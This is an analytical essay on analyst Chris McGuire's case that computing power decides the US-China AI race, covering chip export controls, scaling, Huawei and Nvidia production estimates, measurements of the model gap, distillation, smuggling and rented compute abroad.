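# Chris McGuire on computing power and the US-China AI race

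## Who Chris McGuire is and what he argues

Chris McGuire is an American analyst of technology competition with China and a senior fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations (CFR), a foreign-policy think tank. As a civil servant, he helped write the rules that keep the most powerful AI chips out of China. He argues that computing power largely determines which country leads in artificial intelligence, that the United States can produce far more of it than China, and that Washington should keep that advantage as large as possible. He spent almost three years at the White House developing the policy he now defends, so he has a stake in its success and knows firsthand how officials reasoned.

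### From arms control to AI

McGuire first worked on nuclear weapons in government, and he had a family reason for choosing the subject. His grandfather, a specialist in children's blood diseases, lived in Hiroshima from 1947 to 1949, studied the bomb's effects for the Atomic Bomb Casualty Commission, and wrote some of the first papers linking radiation exposure to leukaemia. McGuire told this story in ChinaTalk's *AI Hardware Net Assessment*, an interview from autumn 2025. After working at the consulting firm McKinsey, he joined the State Department and took on the US-Russian nuclear portfolio, which covered New START, the treaty that limited both countries' long-range nuclear weapons, and the INF Treaty, which banned their ground-launched intermediate-range missiles. By his account, he oversaw the American withdrawal from the INF Treaty in 2018 and 2019, when Washington found that Russia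 was cheating.

By then he saw nuclear arms as the previous century's contest. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *U.S.-China AI Race Escalates + Chip Bans Aren’t Working*, a 2026 podcast episode, he says AI is the strategic technology of the coming century, as nuclear technology was of the last, though he adds that the two differ in other ways. Emerging technology also attracted him because it still had room for new thinking, whereas strategists had studied the nuclear questions at length from the 1950s to the 1980s. He believed his main skill would carry over, since the job in both fields was to explain highly technical measures to a secretary of state who had to decide on them.

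The Council on Foreign Relations' *Chris McGuire* page lists his earlier posts. He directed research and analysis at the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, a temporary body that Congress set up. He also served as a special assistant to the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff and as a senior adviser in the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy. From 2022 to 2024 he was deputy senior director for technology and national security at the National Security Council, where he coordinated policy on AI, semiconductors and technology competition with China. He spent the first months of the second Trump administration back at the State Department, where he continued to estimate how much AI hardware China could produce, and then moved to CFR.

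McGuire's background in arms control still shows in the way he argues. "Net assessment" is a term from Cold War defence planning, where analysts compared two sides' forces. McGuire compares US and Chinese chips in much the same way, looking at how good each chip is, how many each side can make, and how both will change.

### Compute and where it comes from

Compute is the industry's word for computing power. *The U.S. Has AI Competition All Wrong*, published in Foreign Affairs, explains that a learning algorithm performs trillions or quadrillions of calculations. Without processors that can do this quickly, progress in AI stops. Developers now use specialised chips for both training and inference. During training, thousands of chips run together for a long period to develop a model, adjusting its internal settings to the data. Inference is when the finished model runs to answer a question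 or carry out a task.

Both a chip's processing speed and its memory bandwidth can limit AI training and inference. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* (2025), McGuire distinguishes the number of calculations a chip completes per second, which US rules measure as total processing performance, from its memory bandwidth, the amount of data it can move on and off per second. Training needs plenty of both, while inference often depends more on bandwidth. A single query takes far less processing than a training run, but large numbers of queries can require a great deal of hardware. In the ChinaTalk interview, McGuire gives the example of a force of several thousand drones, each constantly sending requests to an AI model. A country operating such a force would need that hardware long after training had ended.

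People expect more chips to produce better AI because of scaling laws. Researchers observed that models improve predictably as developers use more compute and data to train them, with prediction error falling by roughly the same fraction each time compute grows tenfold. This pattern comes from past results and may not continue. It also makes progress expensive, because each further step requires multiplying the compute rather than adding a little. McGuire reports that the compute used in a frontier training run, meaning one that produces a model at or near the best of its day, has grown by an average of 4.2 times a year since 2018. At that rate, a frontier run needs about 74 times as much compute after three years, so a stock of chips just large enough for one run would supply a little over 1 percent of the compute needed for a run of the same length three years later.

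No single country makes these chips from start to finish. Nvidia, an American company, designs most of the leading ones, and TSMC manufactures them in Taiwan, in factories called fabs that depend on machines from other companies. In *Protecting the Foundation*, his testimony to a House subcommittee, McGuire (2025) said these machines make up 70 to 80 percent of the capital cost of an advanced fab. Five firms hold 80 to 85 percent of the world market for them: Applied Materials, KLA and Lam Research in the United States, ASML in the Netherlands and Tokyo Electron in Japan. Their share is higher for the most advanced types, and only ASML makes the extreme-ultraviolet scanner, which is indispensable. The scanner vaporises droplets of molten tin with a laser, 50,000 times a second, to produce the light that prints the finest circuit patterns on silicon. It has more than 100,000 parts and costs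 hundreds of millions of dollars.

Because of this concentration, nobody can make an advanced chip without some American technology. The United States therefore claims the right to control any chip made with that technology, regardless of who designed the chip or where it was made. In 2020, the first Trump administration used this power to cut off Huawei, the Chinese telecoms and electronics firm, from TSMC. McGuire and his colleagues applied the same logic to all of China, but only for certain types of chip.

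### The bet of October 2022

The Biden administration announced its controls in October 2022, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT. The controls banned the export to China of any AI chip as capable as Nvidia's A100, from 2020, and greatly widened the existing restrictions on chipmaking machines. The administration wanted to stop China from assembling the very large clusters of chips needed to develop or run AI models at scale.

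Few people outside the AI companies were then convinced that scaling would continue, and officials disagreed about it. In the Council on Foreign Relations podcast, McGuire recalls that some colleagues were completely sure it would. He somewhat tentatively counts himself among those who thought it a strong possibility but by no means guaranteed. Both groups agreed that the return on the policy was "very positive, no matter what".

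It helps to write the reasoning down. Let *p* be the probability that scaling continues, *B* the benefit of the controls if it does, *b* their benefit if it does not, and *C* their cost, which for simplicity is the same in both cases. The controls are then worth having when

$$pB + (1-p)b > C.$$

Suppose first that they achieve nothing if scaling stops, so that *b* is zero. They are still worthwhile whenever *p* is greater than *C/B*. McGuire's group thought *B* was very large, because AI that could reason as well as people even at narrow tasks would affect military logistics, cyber operations and the whole economy. If *B* is large enough, *p* can be modest, so an official who gave scaling even odds of continuing could support the same policy as one who had no doubts.

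"No matter what" is a stronger claim. It also requires *b* to exceed *C*, so that the controls are better than inaction even if AI stalls. In the podcast, McGuire explains only the case in which AI chips matter a great deal. His other statements suggest what *b* might include. Advanced chips are also used in autonomous weapons and to simulate nuclear and hypersonic systems, and the United States restricted the Soviet Union's access to supercomputers long before chatbots were a concern.

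The downsides are harder to dismiss. China supplied 20 to 25 percent of Nvidia's revenue before the controls. Sebastian Mallaby, the CFR fellow who hosts the podcast, raises a less visible drawback, which is that by treating China as the adversary, Washington may have given up the chance to work with it to keep dangerous AI from terrorists and rogue states. McGuire answers that officials considered this and rejected it, because they did not expect Beijing to cooperate in good faith and thought joint management of the technology far riskier than a clear American lead. If he is right about Beijing, the United States gave up very little, but if he is wrong, the loss is greatest if AI becomes powerful. The "no matter what" claim therefore depends on a reading of Chinese intentions as well as on the arithmetic. The weaker claim, that the controls are a good bet at reasonable odds, does not require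 *b* to exceed *C* and seems to merit more confidence.

Events have since settled *p*. In early December 2026 the National Security Agency was urging organisations to upgrade their encryption because advances in AI had put current systems at risk. That warning is the backdrop to *After Jensen Huang's Testimony, Can Washington Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* (McGuire 2026). How much of the benefit *B* the United States has gained is a separate question, which depends on how far the controls have slowed China. McGuire always expected the benefit to come late, because a fixed shortage of chips hurts more each year as frontier models need more of them. He says this is why the strong model that the Chinese company DeepSeek released in early 2025 did not surprise him.

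### The argument in four premises

McGuire has made his case in pieces, to different audiences. Put in order, it has four premises.

1. AI capability depends heavily on compute. Other things matter too, but a developer with more of it will build a better model than the same developer with less.
2. Compute is the one input in which the United States has a large edge. In data, research talent, algorithms, applications and electricity, McGuire rates China as equal or ahead.
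3. China cannot close that gap with its own chips while the United States and its allies deny it the machines to make them. Even on assumptions generous to Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, he puts its 2025 output at about 5 percent of Nvidia's computing power.
4. Given the stakes, a larger lead is always better than a smaller one, whether or not anyone ever builds AI that matches people at everything.

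He concludes that the United States should refuse to sell China advanced AI chips and should restrict chipmaking machines even more strictly. The United States can deny China these chips only while China can't make its own, so in his testimony he calls controls on the machines the "single most decisive leverage point" in the whole technology competition.

The conclusion needs all four premises. Without premise 1, an AI chip is just a valuable export. Without premise 3, the controls gain only a few years and lose Nvidia its sales in China. Premise 3 also depends on a condition that is only partly met, since McGuire himself complains that Chinese fabs can still buy some of the machines they need for advanced chips. Premise 4 is a judgement about risk and value, which counting chips can't settle. McGuire allows one exception to it. If slowing China down clearly hurt the United States, he would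 want to discuss that, though he disputes most arguments that it does.

A step is also missing between premise 3 and the conclusion. The premise concerns the chips China can make, but a Chinese developer cares about the chips it can use, including those it rents abroad or gets from smugglers. McGuire concedes in the podcast that DeepSeek could legally have trained its next model entirely on the cloud services of Microsoft, Amazon or Google, and he agrees with Mallaby that by then this loophole outweighed the enforcement. In July 2026 the White House said that the Chinese company Moonshot AI had trained its Kimi K3 model on banned American chips in Thailand (Froman and McGuire 2026, *The Latest in U.S.-China AI Competition*). McGuire sees such cases as a reason to tighten the rules. They also mean that the American lead in the compute developers have can be much smaller than the huge American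 lead in chip production.

The US has both tightened and loosened its controls on chip sales to China since 2022. The Biden administration tightened them in 2023 and 2024, but Nvidia could still sell China the H20, a weakened chip that stayed within the limits. The Trump administration blocked H20 sales in April 2025 and reversed itself in July. On 8 December 2025 it announced that it would allow sales of the H200, which has more than six times the H20's processing power. MeriTalk's *Witnesses Warn Congress Against AI Chip Sales to China* reported that the US government would take 25 percent of the profits. In November 2026, amid a scandal over the alleged diversion of Nvidia chips to China, the Commerce Department tightened controls again. Its new rule, in force since 19 November, requires a licence when data centres abroad use advanced chips to provide significant compute to Chinese companies.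 It also extends licensing to chip exports to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). As of 5 December, McGuire expected Congress to pass three further measures by the end of the year, one of which would codify a ban on selling Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips to China for at least 18 months.

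## Why he treats computing power as the deciding input

McGuire's first two premises are that AI capability depends heavily on compute and that compute is the one input in which the United States has a large edge. In *Are We Ready?*, a Council on Foreign Relations (CFR) interview from autumn 2025, he listed hardware, algorithms, data, talent and applications as the inputs to AI. His December 2025 article for CFR added electricity.

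### The comparison of inputs

McGuire thinks Chinese developers have at least as much data as American ones, because they can use data from both inside and outside China's internet firewall. He sees no great advantage for either side in algorithms, the methods by which models learn, and says any American lab would hire DeepSeek's engineers. On talent, he says China has about four times as many people as the United States. He also thinks Chinese companies turn models into applications faster than American ones, which are more concerned with safety. He expects China to have no trouble with electricity or building permits, both of which delay American data centres.

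His statements on talent do not quite agree. In the December article, he rates China as equal or ahead, without qualification. But in the interview, he said that American universities probably still attract the very best people and that the United States still leads in high-quality research, since the top 1 percent of papers often matter more than all the rest. Only a few companies build frontier models, so the best researchers may well matter more than the total number of engineers.

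He also allows that the US may have an edge in algorithms. In CFR's *DeepSeek V4 Signals a New Phase in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry* (2026), he wrote that Chinese labs were largely keeping pace on efficiency, but the American lead might be growing because US companies use AI to speed up work on their next models. Such an edge would come partly from compute, since using AI for research takes chips.

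The list omits money. American cloud companies invest seven times as much in AI data centres as their Chinese competitors, which McGuire attributes to the Chinese companies being unable to get the chips to fill them. Experts cited by Egypt Independent mention limited capital as well as restricted chips. According to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute in 2025 as two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Zhipu (also called Z.ai), combined. Companies that small might not match American spending even if Washington let them buy every chip they wanted. Premise 2 is right about hardware, but some of the shortfall may come from smaller budgets, which export controls did not cause.

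### Three meanings of "decisive"

"Compute is decisive" can mean three things: that compute drives capability, that the US and China differ more in compute than in anything else, or that compute is the input a government can withhold. McGuire believes all three, but each needs different evidence.

Scaling laws are the best evidence that compute drives capability. The link is much less consistent when comparing models from different companies. The research group Epoch AI combines many tests into one capability score. GPT-4 scored about 126 in March 2023, and GPT-5 scored 150 in August 2025. DeepSeek trained its R1 model, released in January 2025, with an estimated 4 × 10²⁴ calculations. The American company xAI used nearly 90 times as many for Grok 3, released a month later, but both models scored about 139. By November 2025, Moonshot AI had reached 145 with Kimi K2 Thinking, using only slightly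 more training compute than R1.

These figures leave out the compute used for experiments and answering questions, and some are rough estimates. They are compatible with premise 1, which is only that the *same* developer does better with more compute. But they suggest that a skilled team can make up for a very large shortage, at least for a while, and perhaps with help from other companies' models.

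The evidence that the US and China differ most in compute comes from counting chips and comparing inputs, which can't show how much the difference matters. China's large lead in electricity, for instance, is of little use without chips to power.

Governments may be able to withhold compute because advanced chips are physical objects made in a handful of factories. McGuire thinks these chips are the hardest thing in the world for China to make for itself. Published algorithms and downloadable models, by contrast, cross borders freely. That difference could justify controls on chips even if compute were only moderately important, provided officials can enforce them.

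Whether the compute is for training or inference also matters. Jordan Schneider, the founder of ChinaTalk, argues in CFR's *The Real AI Race Isn’t About Models. It’s About Compute* that training a model takes far less compute than delivering it to many users. He expects data and algorithms to even out between the US and China, so that a country's gains will depend on how much AI it can run. By his count, the rest of the world has 10 to 12 times as much compute as China, including what each can rent. The argument in a May 2025 RAND commentary also depends on compute for running models at scale.

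This version of the argument is easier to defend because a rival that copies a finished model still needs computing power to answer each query. McGuire's best example is DeepSeek's V4 Pro, released in April 2026. The company admitted that it lacked the chips to offer the model to most customers. The shortage matters less outside China, where American cloud companies can run Chinese open-weight models for their own customers. The two uses of compute also partly overlap because, as McGuire points out, a model that spends longer processing a question tends to give a better answer.

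### Why he expects the shortage to bite harder

McGuire claims that controls hurt more with time because, by his figure, the compute used in frontier training runs multiplies by 4.2 each year. After two years, a run needs about 18 times as much compute. But China's stock of chips is growing too. If it doubled every year, it would be four times as large after two years, and a frontier run that had taken China three months would take about 13 months.

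In spring 2026, McGuire said on the Council on Foreign Relations podcast that it was "not impossible" that by 2027 or 2028 China would lack the computing power at home to train a frontier model in any reasonable time, unless the United States sold it a lot. He added that a developer could in theory make up the shortfall by training for two years, but the frontier would have advanced by then.

Fast growth alone doesn't make China fall further behind. Let *r* be the ratio of American to Chinese compute, and let *a* be the factor by which better methods, available to both sides, cut the compute needed for a given result each year. If nothing else matters, Chinese developers trail by

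$$\text{lag in years} = \frac{\ln r}{\ln (4.2\,a)}.$$

If *r* = 10 and, for illustration, *a* = 3, the lag is about 11 months, and it stays there as long as the ratio stays at ten, even as both sides grow. If China's compute only doubles each year while American compute grows 4.2 times, after two years the ratio is 44 and the lag is 18 months. So McGuire's claim requires China's compute to grow more slowly than America's, which depends on chips (his third premise) rather than on scaling.

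### DeepSeek and Kimi K3

The main objection to this view is that Chinese models have stayed close to American ones. Business Today (2026), reporting on Stanford University's AI Index, wrote that DeepSeek's R1 briefly matched the best American system in February 2025, more than two years after the controls began. Sebastian Mallaby told McGuire on the podcast that this felt like a blow to the policy. McGuire replied that in 2025 a developer could still build a good model with relatively few chips. He cited private speculation that DeepSeek's true cost was around $500 million, which is far more than the company implied but an amount a state-backed effort could afford.

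That reply was reasonable in 2025, but it becomes less convincing each time another strong Chinese model appears. Moonshot announced Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026) reports that K3 had 2.8 trillion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model, and ranked third on an index by the testing firm Artificial Analysis, behind one model each from Anthropic and OpenAI. K3 beat Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 on 12 of the 35 tests on Moonshot's own list.

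Government testers found a wider gap in hacking. For the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), Britain's AI Security Institute and America's Center for AI Standards and Innovation asked models to exploit 41 known flaws in the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. The best models gained full control in 20 cases on average, and K3 in none. In a simulated attack on a company network, K3 completed 17 of 32 steps on average, compared with 28.5 for the best American models, though it completed the whole attack once in ten attempts. McGuire says the assessment puts K3 about six months behind in cyber capabilities. The published text charts K3 against the American trend but gives no figure in months.

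Besides its claim about banned chips in Thailand, the White House accused Moonshot of distillation, which means training a model on another model's outputs. The Decoder reported that Michael Kratsios, the US science adviser, named Anthropic's models as the source. According to the Taiwanese news report *路透：算力禁令加防蒸餾 中國AI模型延期* (陳, 2026), Moonshot denied that K3's performance came from distillation and credited its own architectural improvements. McGuire notes that K3 often identifies itself as Claude and writes like it. This suggests distillation, but text by Claude is also common on the internet and could have entered any developer's training data. *GLM-5.5 und Kimi K4 kommen wohl später* (KIberblick, 2026) cites a report in The Information that Nvidia hardware outside China was decisive for K3's development.

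McGuire concluded in his interview with Froman that China was managing to stay about six to eight months behind the United States, but only by relying more heavily on American technology.

### How large the model gap is

To express a gap in months, testers usually ask how long ago an American model was as good as the best Chinese model is now. CAISI (2026) borrowed a method from school examinations for its study of DeepSeek V4 Pro. It gives each model *i* an ability θ and each task *j* a difficulty δ, and assumes that the chance of success is

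$$p_{ij} = \sigma(\theta_i - \delta_j),$$

where σ is a curve that rises from 0 to 1 as ability overtakes difficulty. Fitting this to thousands of results gives one ability score per model, which CAISI can set against the American trend. DeepSeek V4 Pro came out level with GPT-5, then about eight months old.

Other testers make different comparisons. UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* covers only hacking. Epoch AI has compared open-weight models with closed ones, and Mozilla examined Chinese open-weight models in a report covered in Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*. Most of the strongest open-weight models are Chinese, so these comparisons are a fair guide to the gap between the US and China.

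| Source | What it compares | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Chinese and US models, 2023 to 2025 | 7 months on average (range 4 to 14) |
| CAISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro in five fields, spring 2026 | About 8 months |
| Epoch AI | Open-weight and closed models, January to May 2026 | 4 months on average |
| UK AISI | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro in hacking, mid-2026 | 4 to 7 months |
| Froman and McGuire | China's general position after Kimi K3, July 2026 | 6 to 8 months |
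| Tom's Hardware, on Mozilla | Chinese open-weight models, 2026 | 4 months |

McGuire's estimate is towards the high end. The Asia Society's estimate of two to three months is lower than any in the table. The choice of tests explains much of the spread between estimates. CAISI found that the tests DeepSeek chose put V4 Pro only about two months behind. On familiar mathematics problems, V4 Pro scored 96 or 97 percent, almost as high as OpenAI's GPT-5.5. On a private programming test, which developers could not have trained for, V4 Pro scored 44 percent and GPT-5.5 scored 78.

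For the same reason, gaps in percentage points can look tiny. When the leading models all score near the top of a test, a few points can represent half a year of progress. Stanford put the gap at 2.7 percent in March 2026. Bloomberg Intelligence put it at 9 percent in May and a record low of 6 percent in June, according to ChinaTechNews' *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026). *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), in the state newspaper China Daily, gave about 3 percent in October. These figures use different measures, so they don't form a series.

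McGuire's argument depends more on the trend in the gap than on its size, and the testers disagree about the trend too. CAISI's chart shows the gap widening up to V4 Pro, whereas The Decoder points out that Artificial Analysis's index shows it roughly constant. UK AISI found that the gap in hacking had narrowed from the 6 to 10 months that held through most of 2025. Schneider recalls a gap of 18 months soon after ChatGPT's release, then nine, then twelve, and about six by July 2026. On balance, the American lead in models had not grown by the summer of 2026, after nearly four years of controls.

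### Distillation and the loopholes

McGuire says the gap has stayed small because China still gets American chips and learns from American models. Mallaby explained on the podcast how this learning works. To teach a model advanced physics, a leading lab may pay physicists with doctorates to write problems and solutions. A follower can avoid much of that expense by putting questions to the finished model and training on its answers. A Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents, carried by AsiaOne as *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), found increasingly sophisticated use of the technique. Anthropic said in September 2026 that it had seen nearly 200 million suspicious exchanges with Claude, and named Alibaba, Moonshot and Z.ai.

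Distillation replaces only part of training and doesn't reduce the compute needed to serve users. McGuire concludes that Washington should cut off the chips China still needs for the rest of training and for serving users. He also concedes that distillation becomes more useful as American models improve, which helps followers improve too.

His other evidence is what Chinese developers say about themselves. DeepSeek has repeatedly called compute its biggest constraint, including in a December 2025 technical paper. In January 2026 Tang Jie, the founder of Z.ai, said the gap with the United States might be widening, and the head of Alibaba's Qwen models put the chance of beating leading American labs at 20 percent or less, according to the newsletter TheWhiteBox. Companies rarely gain by admitting weaknesses, so these statements deserve some weight. They show that more chips would help, though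 not by how much. Five months after Tang's warning, Z.ai's GLM-5.2 topped a global ranking for agentic coding, in which models carry out programming tasks on their own.

McGuire's replies could explain almost any result, since he can say the controls are working if the gap widens and that China is exploiting loopholes if it doesn't. If Moonshot needed American chips obtained through loopholes to build K3, that supports the claim that compute drives capability, but it counts against the claim that a government can withhold compute.

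McGuire has made predictions that could prove wrong. In April 2026 he wrote that closing the loopholes would give the United States a lead of "years, not months", and in July he predicted that the lead would grow within a year. The rule on overseas data centres that took effect on 19 November has begun to test these predictions. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) quotes unnamed insiders who say that Moonshot expects the interval between its major models to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses all its overseas compute. Z.ai has already missed its November date for GLM-5.5.

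Z.ai's delay is weak evidence about chips, because the rule was only days old and one insider partly blamed American labs' better defences against distillation. DeepSeek's researchers reportedly estimated in October that losing distillation altogether could increase their lag to nine months, from three to six, according to The News International's *US chip curbs and distillation crackdown slow Chinese AI model rollouts* (2026). Moonshot's forecast relates more directly to compute, but it is only a forecast, and the company has been renting more capacity in Europe.

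Since both restrictions have tightened at once, a wider gap in 2027 would not show which of them caused it. A fairer test would compare each Chinese model's lag with the compute its developer used, including rented and smuggled chips. McGuire would be right about what drives capability if developers cut off from American hardware fell well behind those that still had it, but he would struggle to explain the result if they stayed within six months.

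## How far behind China is in chips and whether it can catch up

McGuire's third premise is that China can't make enough AI chips to close the compute gap while other countries deny it chipmaking machines. He argues this most fully in his December 2025 article for the Council on Foreign Relations, which compares Huawei with Nvidia using the plans both companies had published for the next few years.

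### Quality multiplied by quantity

McGuire estimated the two companies' aggregate compute by multiplying each chip's speed, measured as total processing performance (TPP), by the number of chips he expected each company to make. He took the speeds from the companies' roadmaps.

McGuire found that the best American chips were about five times as powerful as Huawei's best in late 2025, and he expected them to be 17 times as powerful by late 2027. Huawei's new chip for 2026, the Ascend 950, would have a lower total processing performance than the Ascend 910C it already sold.

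Production was harder to estimate. The Commerce Department said Huawei would make 200,000 AI chips in 2025, while people familiar with the company's plans said 300,000 to 400,000. McGuire assumed production at the top of the public estimates in his median case and twice that in his high case.

| | 2025 | 2026 | 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Huawei chips, median case | 400,000 | 1 million | 2 million |
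| Huawei chips, high case | 800,000 | 2 million | 4 million |
| Nvidia chips | 4.5 million | 6.75 million | 10.125 million |
| Huawei's compute as a share of Nvidia's, high case | 5% | 4% | 2% |

In the median case, Huawei's share starts below 3 percent and falls to 1 percent by 2027.

The high case for 2027 shows how much quality matters. Huawei makes 4 million chips and Nvidia 10.125 million, so Huawei has about 40 percent as many chips but only 2 percent as much compute. If *q* is the power of the average Nvidia chip relative to the average Huawei chip, then

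$$\frac{4}{10.125} \times \frac{1}{q} \approx 0.02, \quad \text{so} \quad q \approx 20.$$

In his earlier ChinaTalk interview, McGuire used a multiple of 26 for 2027. The multiple varies with the chips being compared, and 2 percent is rounded, but his conclusion doesn't depend on a precise figure. Even if *q* were only 10, Huawei would have 4 percent of Nvidia's compute.

Other measures make the gap look smaller. *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* (Blablová and Rahman, 2025) found only a threefold difference in 16-bit arithmetic between the 910C and Nvidia's B200, down from about tenfold in 2018. Epoch AI estimates that the most capable version of the Ascend 950 may offer as much memory bandwidth per dollar as Nvidia's B300, which matters for inference. But TPP ignores Nvidia's advantages in software and reliability. DeepSeek's researchers found that the 910C performed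 only 60 percent as well as Nvidia's H100, although its TPP is nearly 80 percent as high.

### Machines, yields and memory

In the ChinaTalk interview, McGuire calculated that Huawei would need to make about 200 million chips in 2027 to make up for their weaker performance and match Nvidia. He assumed that 30 percent of chips would survive fabrication and 75 percent packaging, and that half of production would go to AI chips rather than phones and other products. On those assumptions, Huawei would need 11 million wafers, the silicon discs on which factories print chips. TSMC makes about 17 million a year for all its customers.

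China's first obstacle is its chipmaking machines. Huawei's manufacturer, SMIC, has no extreme-ultraviolet scanners, so it has to print fine patterns in several passes on older machines, which is slower and costlier. Epoch AI reports that SMIC's best process in mass production fits 113 million transistors per square millimetre, compared with 224 million for the TSMC process that Nvidia will use for its Rubin chips. Epoch doesn't expect China to have its own advanced scanners until after 2030. Huawei is more optimistic. *Securing the AGI Laurel*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, describes a reported prototype with a target of volume production in 2027.

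Then there is yield, the share of chips that work. Blablová and Rahman put SMIC's yield below 50 percent and TSMC's at 90 percent for comparable processes. Larger pieces of silicon, or dies, are more likely to contain a defect. If defects are spread evenly and a die of area *A*₀ has yield *Y*₀, a die of area *A* has yield

$$Y = Y_0^{A/A_0}.$$

Epoch AI illustrates how yield falls with die size: if 70 percent of 137-square-millimetre phone chips are usable, only 12 percent of 800-square-millimetre dies made the same way would be. Low yields on large dies may explain why Huawei's Ascend 950 is weaker than its predecessor. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei cut the area of each die from about 665 to 400 square millimetres, which would raise the yield from 18 to 35 percent under the same assumptions. McGuire had already suspected that Huawei was struggling to make the larger chips in China and that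 TSMC had made most of the earlier ones. TSMC illicitly made nearly three million Ascend dies for Huawei in 2023 and 2024.

For now, memory is the tightest limit on China's AI chip production. AI chips need high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which manufacturers make by stacking memory dies. Chinese companies stockpiled more than 10 million foreign stacks before the United States restricted sales in December 2024, and Epoch AI expects the stockpile to run out in 2026. It estimates that Huawei will make 1.5 million chips this year. Only about 240,000 of them will use Chinese HBM, another 750,000 will use a slower kind of memory, and the rest will depend on stockpiled or smuggled HBM.

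China's main memory maker, CXMT, is expanding quickly, so this limit should ease. Epoch AI estimates that in 2026 Nvidia has 73 times as much usable HBM as Huawei can get from Chinese suppliers, and 2.7 times as much compute per gigabyte of it. Together these give Nvidia an advantage of nearly 200 times in total compute. By 2028, Epoch expects Nvidia's memory advantage to shrink to 11 times but its advantage in compute per gigabyte to grow to 9 times, leaving a total advantage of about 100 times. More Chinese memory would therefore help Huawei, but its weaker chips would still hold it back.

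### How the forecasts have held up

McGuire underestimated how many chips Huawei would make in 2025. He had given some weight to the Commerce Department's figure of 200,000, but Epoch AI now estimates 800,000, the number he used in his high case. Chinese factories may not have been able to make that many on their own, since a teardown of Huawei's 910C found dies from TSMC and memory from South Korea.

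Epoch AI's estimate of 1.5 million Huawei chips for 2026 is halfway between McGuire's two cases. In terms of performance, it estimates that Huawei's output equals 880,000 H100s (Nvidia's leading chip of 2022) and Nvidia's equals 23 million. Huawei's share is just under 4 percent, or 6 percent at the high end of the estimate. This matches McGuire's high case and is somewhat above his median case. Epoch AI's figures also come from a model, because Huawei doesn't publish its production.

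McGuire's forecast for 2027 now looks less accurate. *华为全联接大会* (董, 2026) reports that in September 2026 Huawei moved the Ascend 960DT forward by three quarters, to early 2027. The chip will perform 4 quadrillion 4-bit operations per second, twice as many as its predecessor, according to *刚刚，华为昇腾960超节点提前登场！* (李, 2026). Nvidia's Rubin performs about 35 quadrillion, which would make it roughly nine times as fast. Nvidia's still larger Rubin Ultra system has reportedly been delayed to 2028. McGuire's 17-fold difference for late 2027 therefore looks too high, and his assumption that Huawei would make only 950s that year looks too pessimistic. If all 4 million chips in his high case were 960s, Huawei's share would be about 4 percent rather than 2.

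Better chip designs don't increase Huawei's manufacturing capacity. Peddie (2026) reports in *Huawei pulls Ascend roadmap forward again* that the company admitted supply could not keep up with demand. Shilov (2026) reports in *Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips supply* that Huawei also shelved the global launch of its AI chips because it could not meet demand in China. Even after the new roadmap, Somala and Bye (2026) expect in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* that Huawei will remain about four years behind Nvidia in chip performance and compute production until 2030.

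*What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026) uses satellite images to estimate how much compute Huawei has installed at its site in Inner Mongolia, one of the largest AI data centres in China. Cottier and Bye estimated the site's power capacity from the cooling equipment on its roofs, then used Huawei's sales to work out which chips were probably inside. They arrived at 81,000 H100-equivalents, with a 90 percent range of 36,000 to 141,000. That is about 7 percent of the compute at Colossus 2, the SpaceX data centre in Tennessee, or about 12 percent at the top of the range. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) projects that the site will reach 141,000 H100-equivalents in early 2028.

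### Chips that China buys, smuggles and rents

McGuire's comparison covers what Huawei makes, but Chinese developers also use foreign chips. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* estimates the total computing power available to them at about 2.8 million H100-equivalents, with a 90 percent range of 1.8 to 4.8 million.

| Source of China's compute | H100-equivalents | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
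| Foreign chips bought legally | 460,000 | 395,000 to 570,000 |
| Smuggled chips | 452,000 | 193,500 to 1,345,000 |
| Chinese chips | 904,000 | 560,000 to 1,100,000 |
| Chips rented abroad | 1,026,000 | 600,000 to 1,800,000 |

By this count, Chinese chips supply only about a third of the total. China can use about a seventh of the 20 million H100-equivalents that Epoch AI counted worldwide, a much larger share than one would expect from Huawei's output, which is 4 percent of Nvidia's. A second ChinaTalk estimate, based on what Chinese models would need, came to nearly the same total. The figures for smuggling and renting are still very uncertain. News of one alleged plot to sell $2.6 billion of Nvidia chips to China raised the estimate of chips smuggled in 2025 from 240,000 to 312,000 H100-equivalents.

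The Megaspeed case shows why the count is difficult. Investigators are examining whether the Singapore-based company diverted Nvidia chips to China. Megaspeed became a certified Nvidia cloud provider in November 2023, weeks after Washington barred sales to Chinese-headquartered companies anywhere in the world. McGuire writes that it had no customers and ended the year with $5.7 million in cash. Yet it won a commitment from Alibaba, raised billions of dollars and spent billions on AI chips. Its suppliers needed no licence because it was formally a Singaporean company.

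Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told senators in December 2026 that he hadn't known about any diversion at the time, and he didn't say how many chips Megaspeed had received. But even one purchase on this scale matters, because $1 billion buys 25,000 B300 chips at Epoch AI's rough price of $40,000 each. Together, those chips have about three-quarters as much compute as Horinger.

The November 2026 rule on remote access targets the rented chips, the largest group in the table. If ChinaTalk's estimate is right, full enforcement could remove more than a third of the compute available to Chinese companies.

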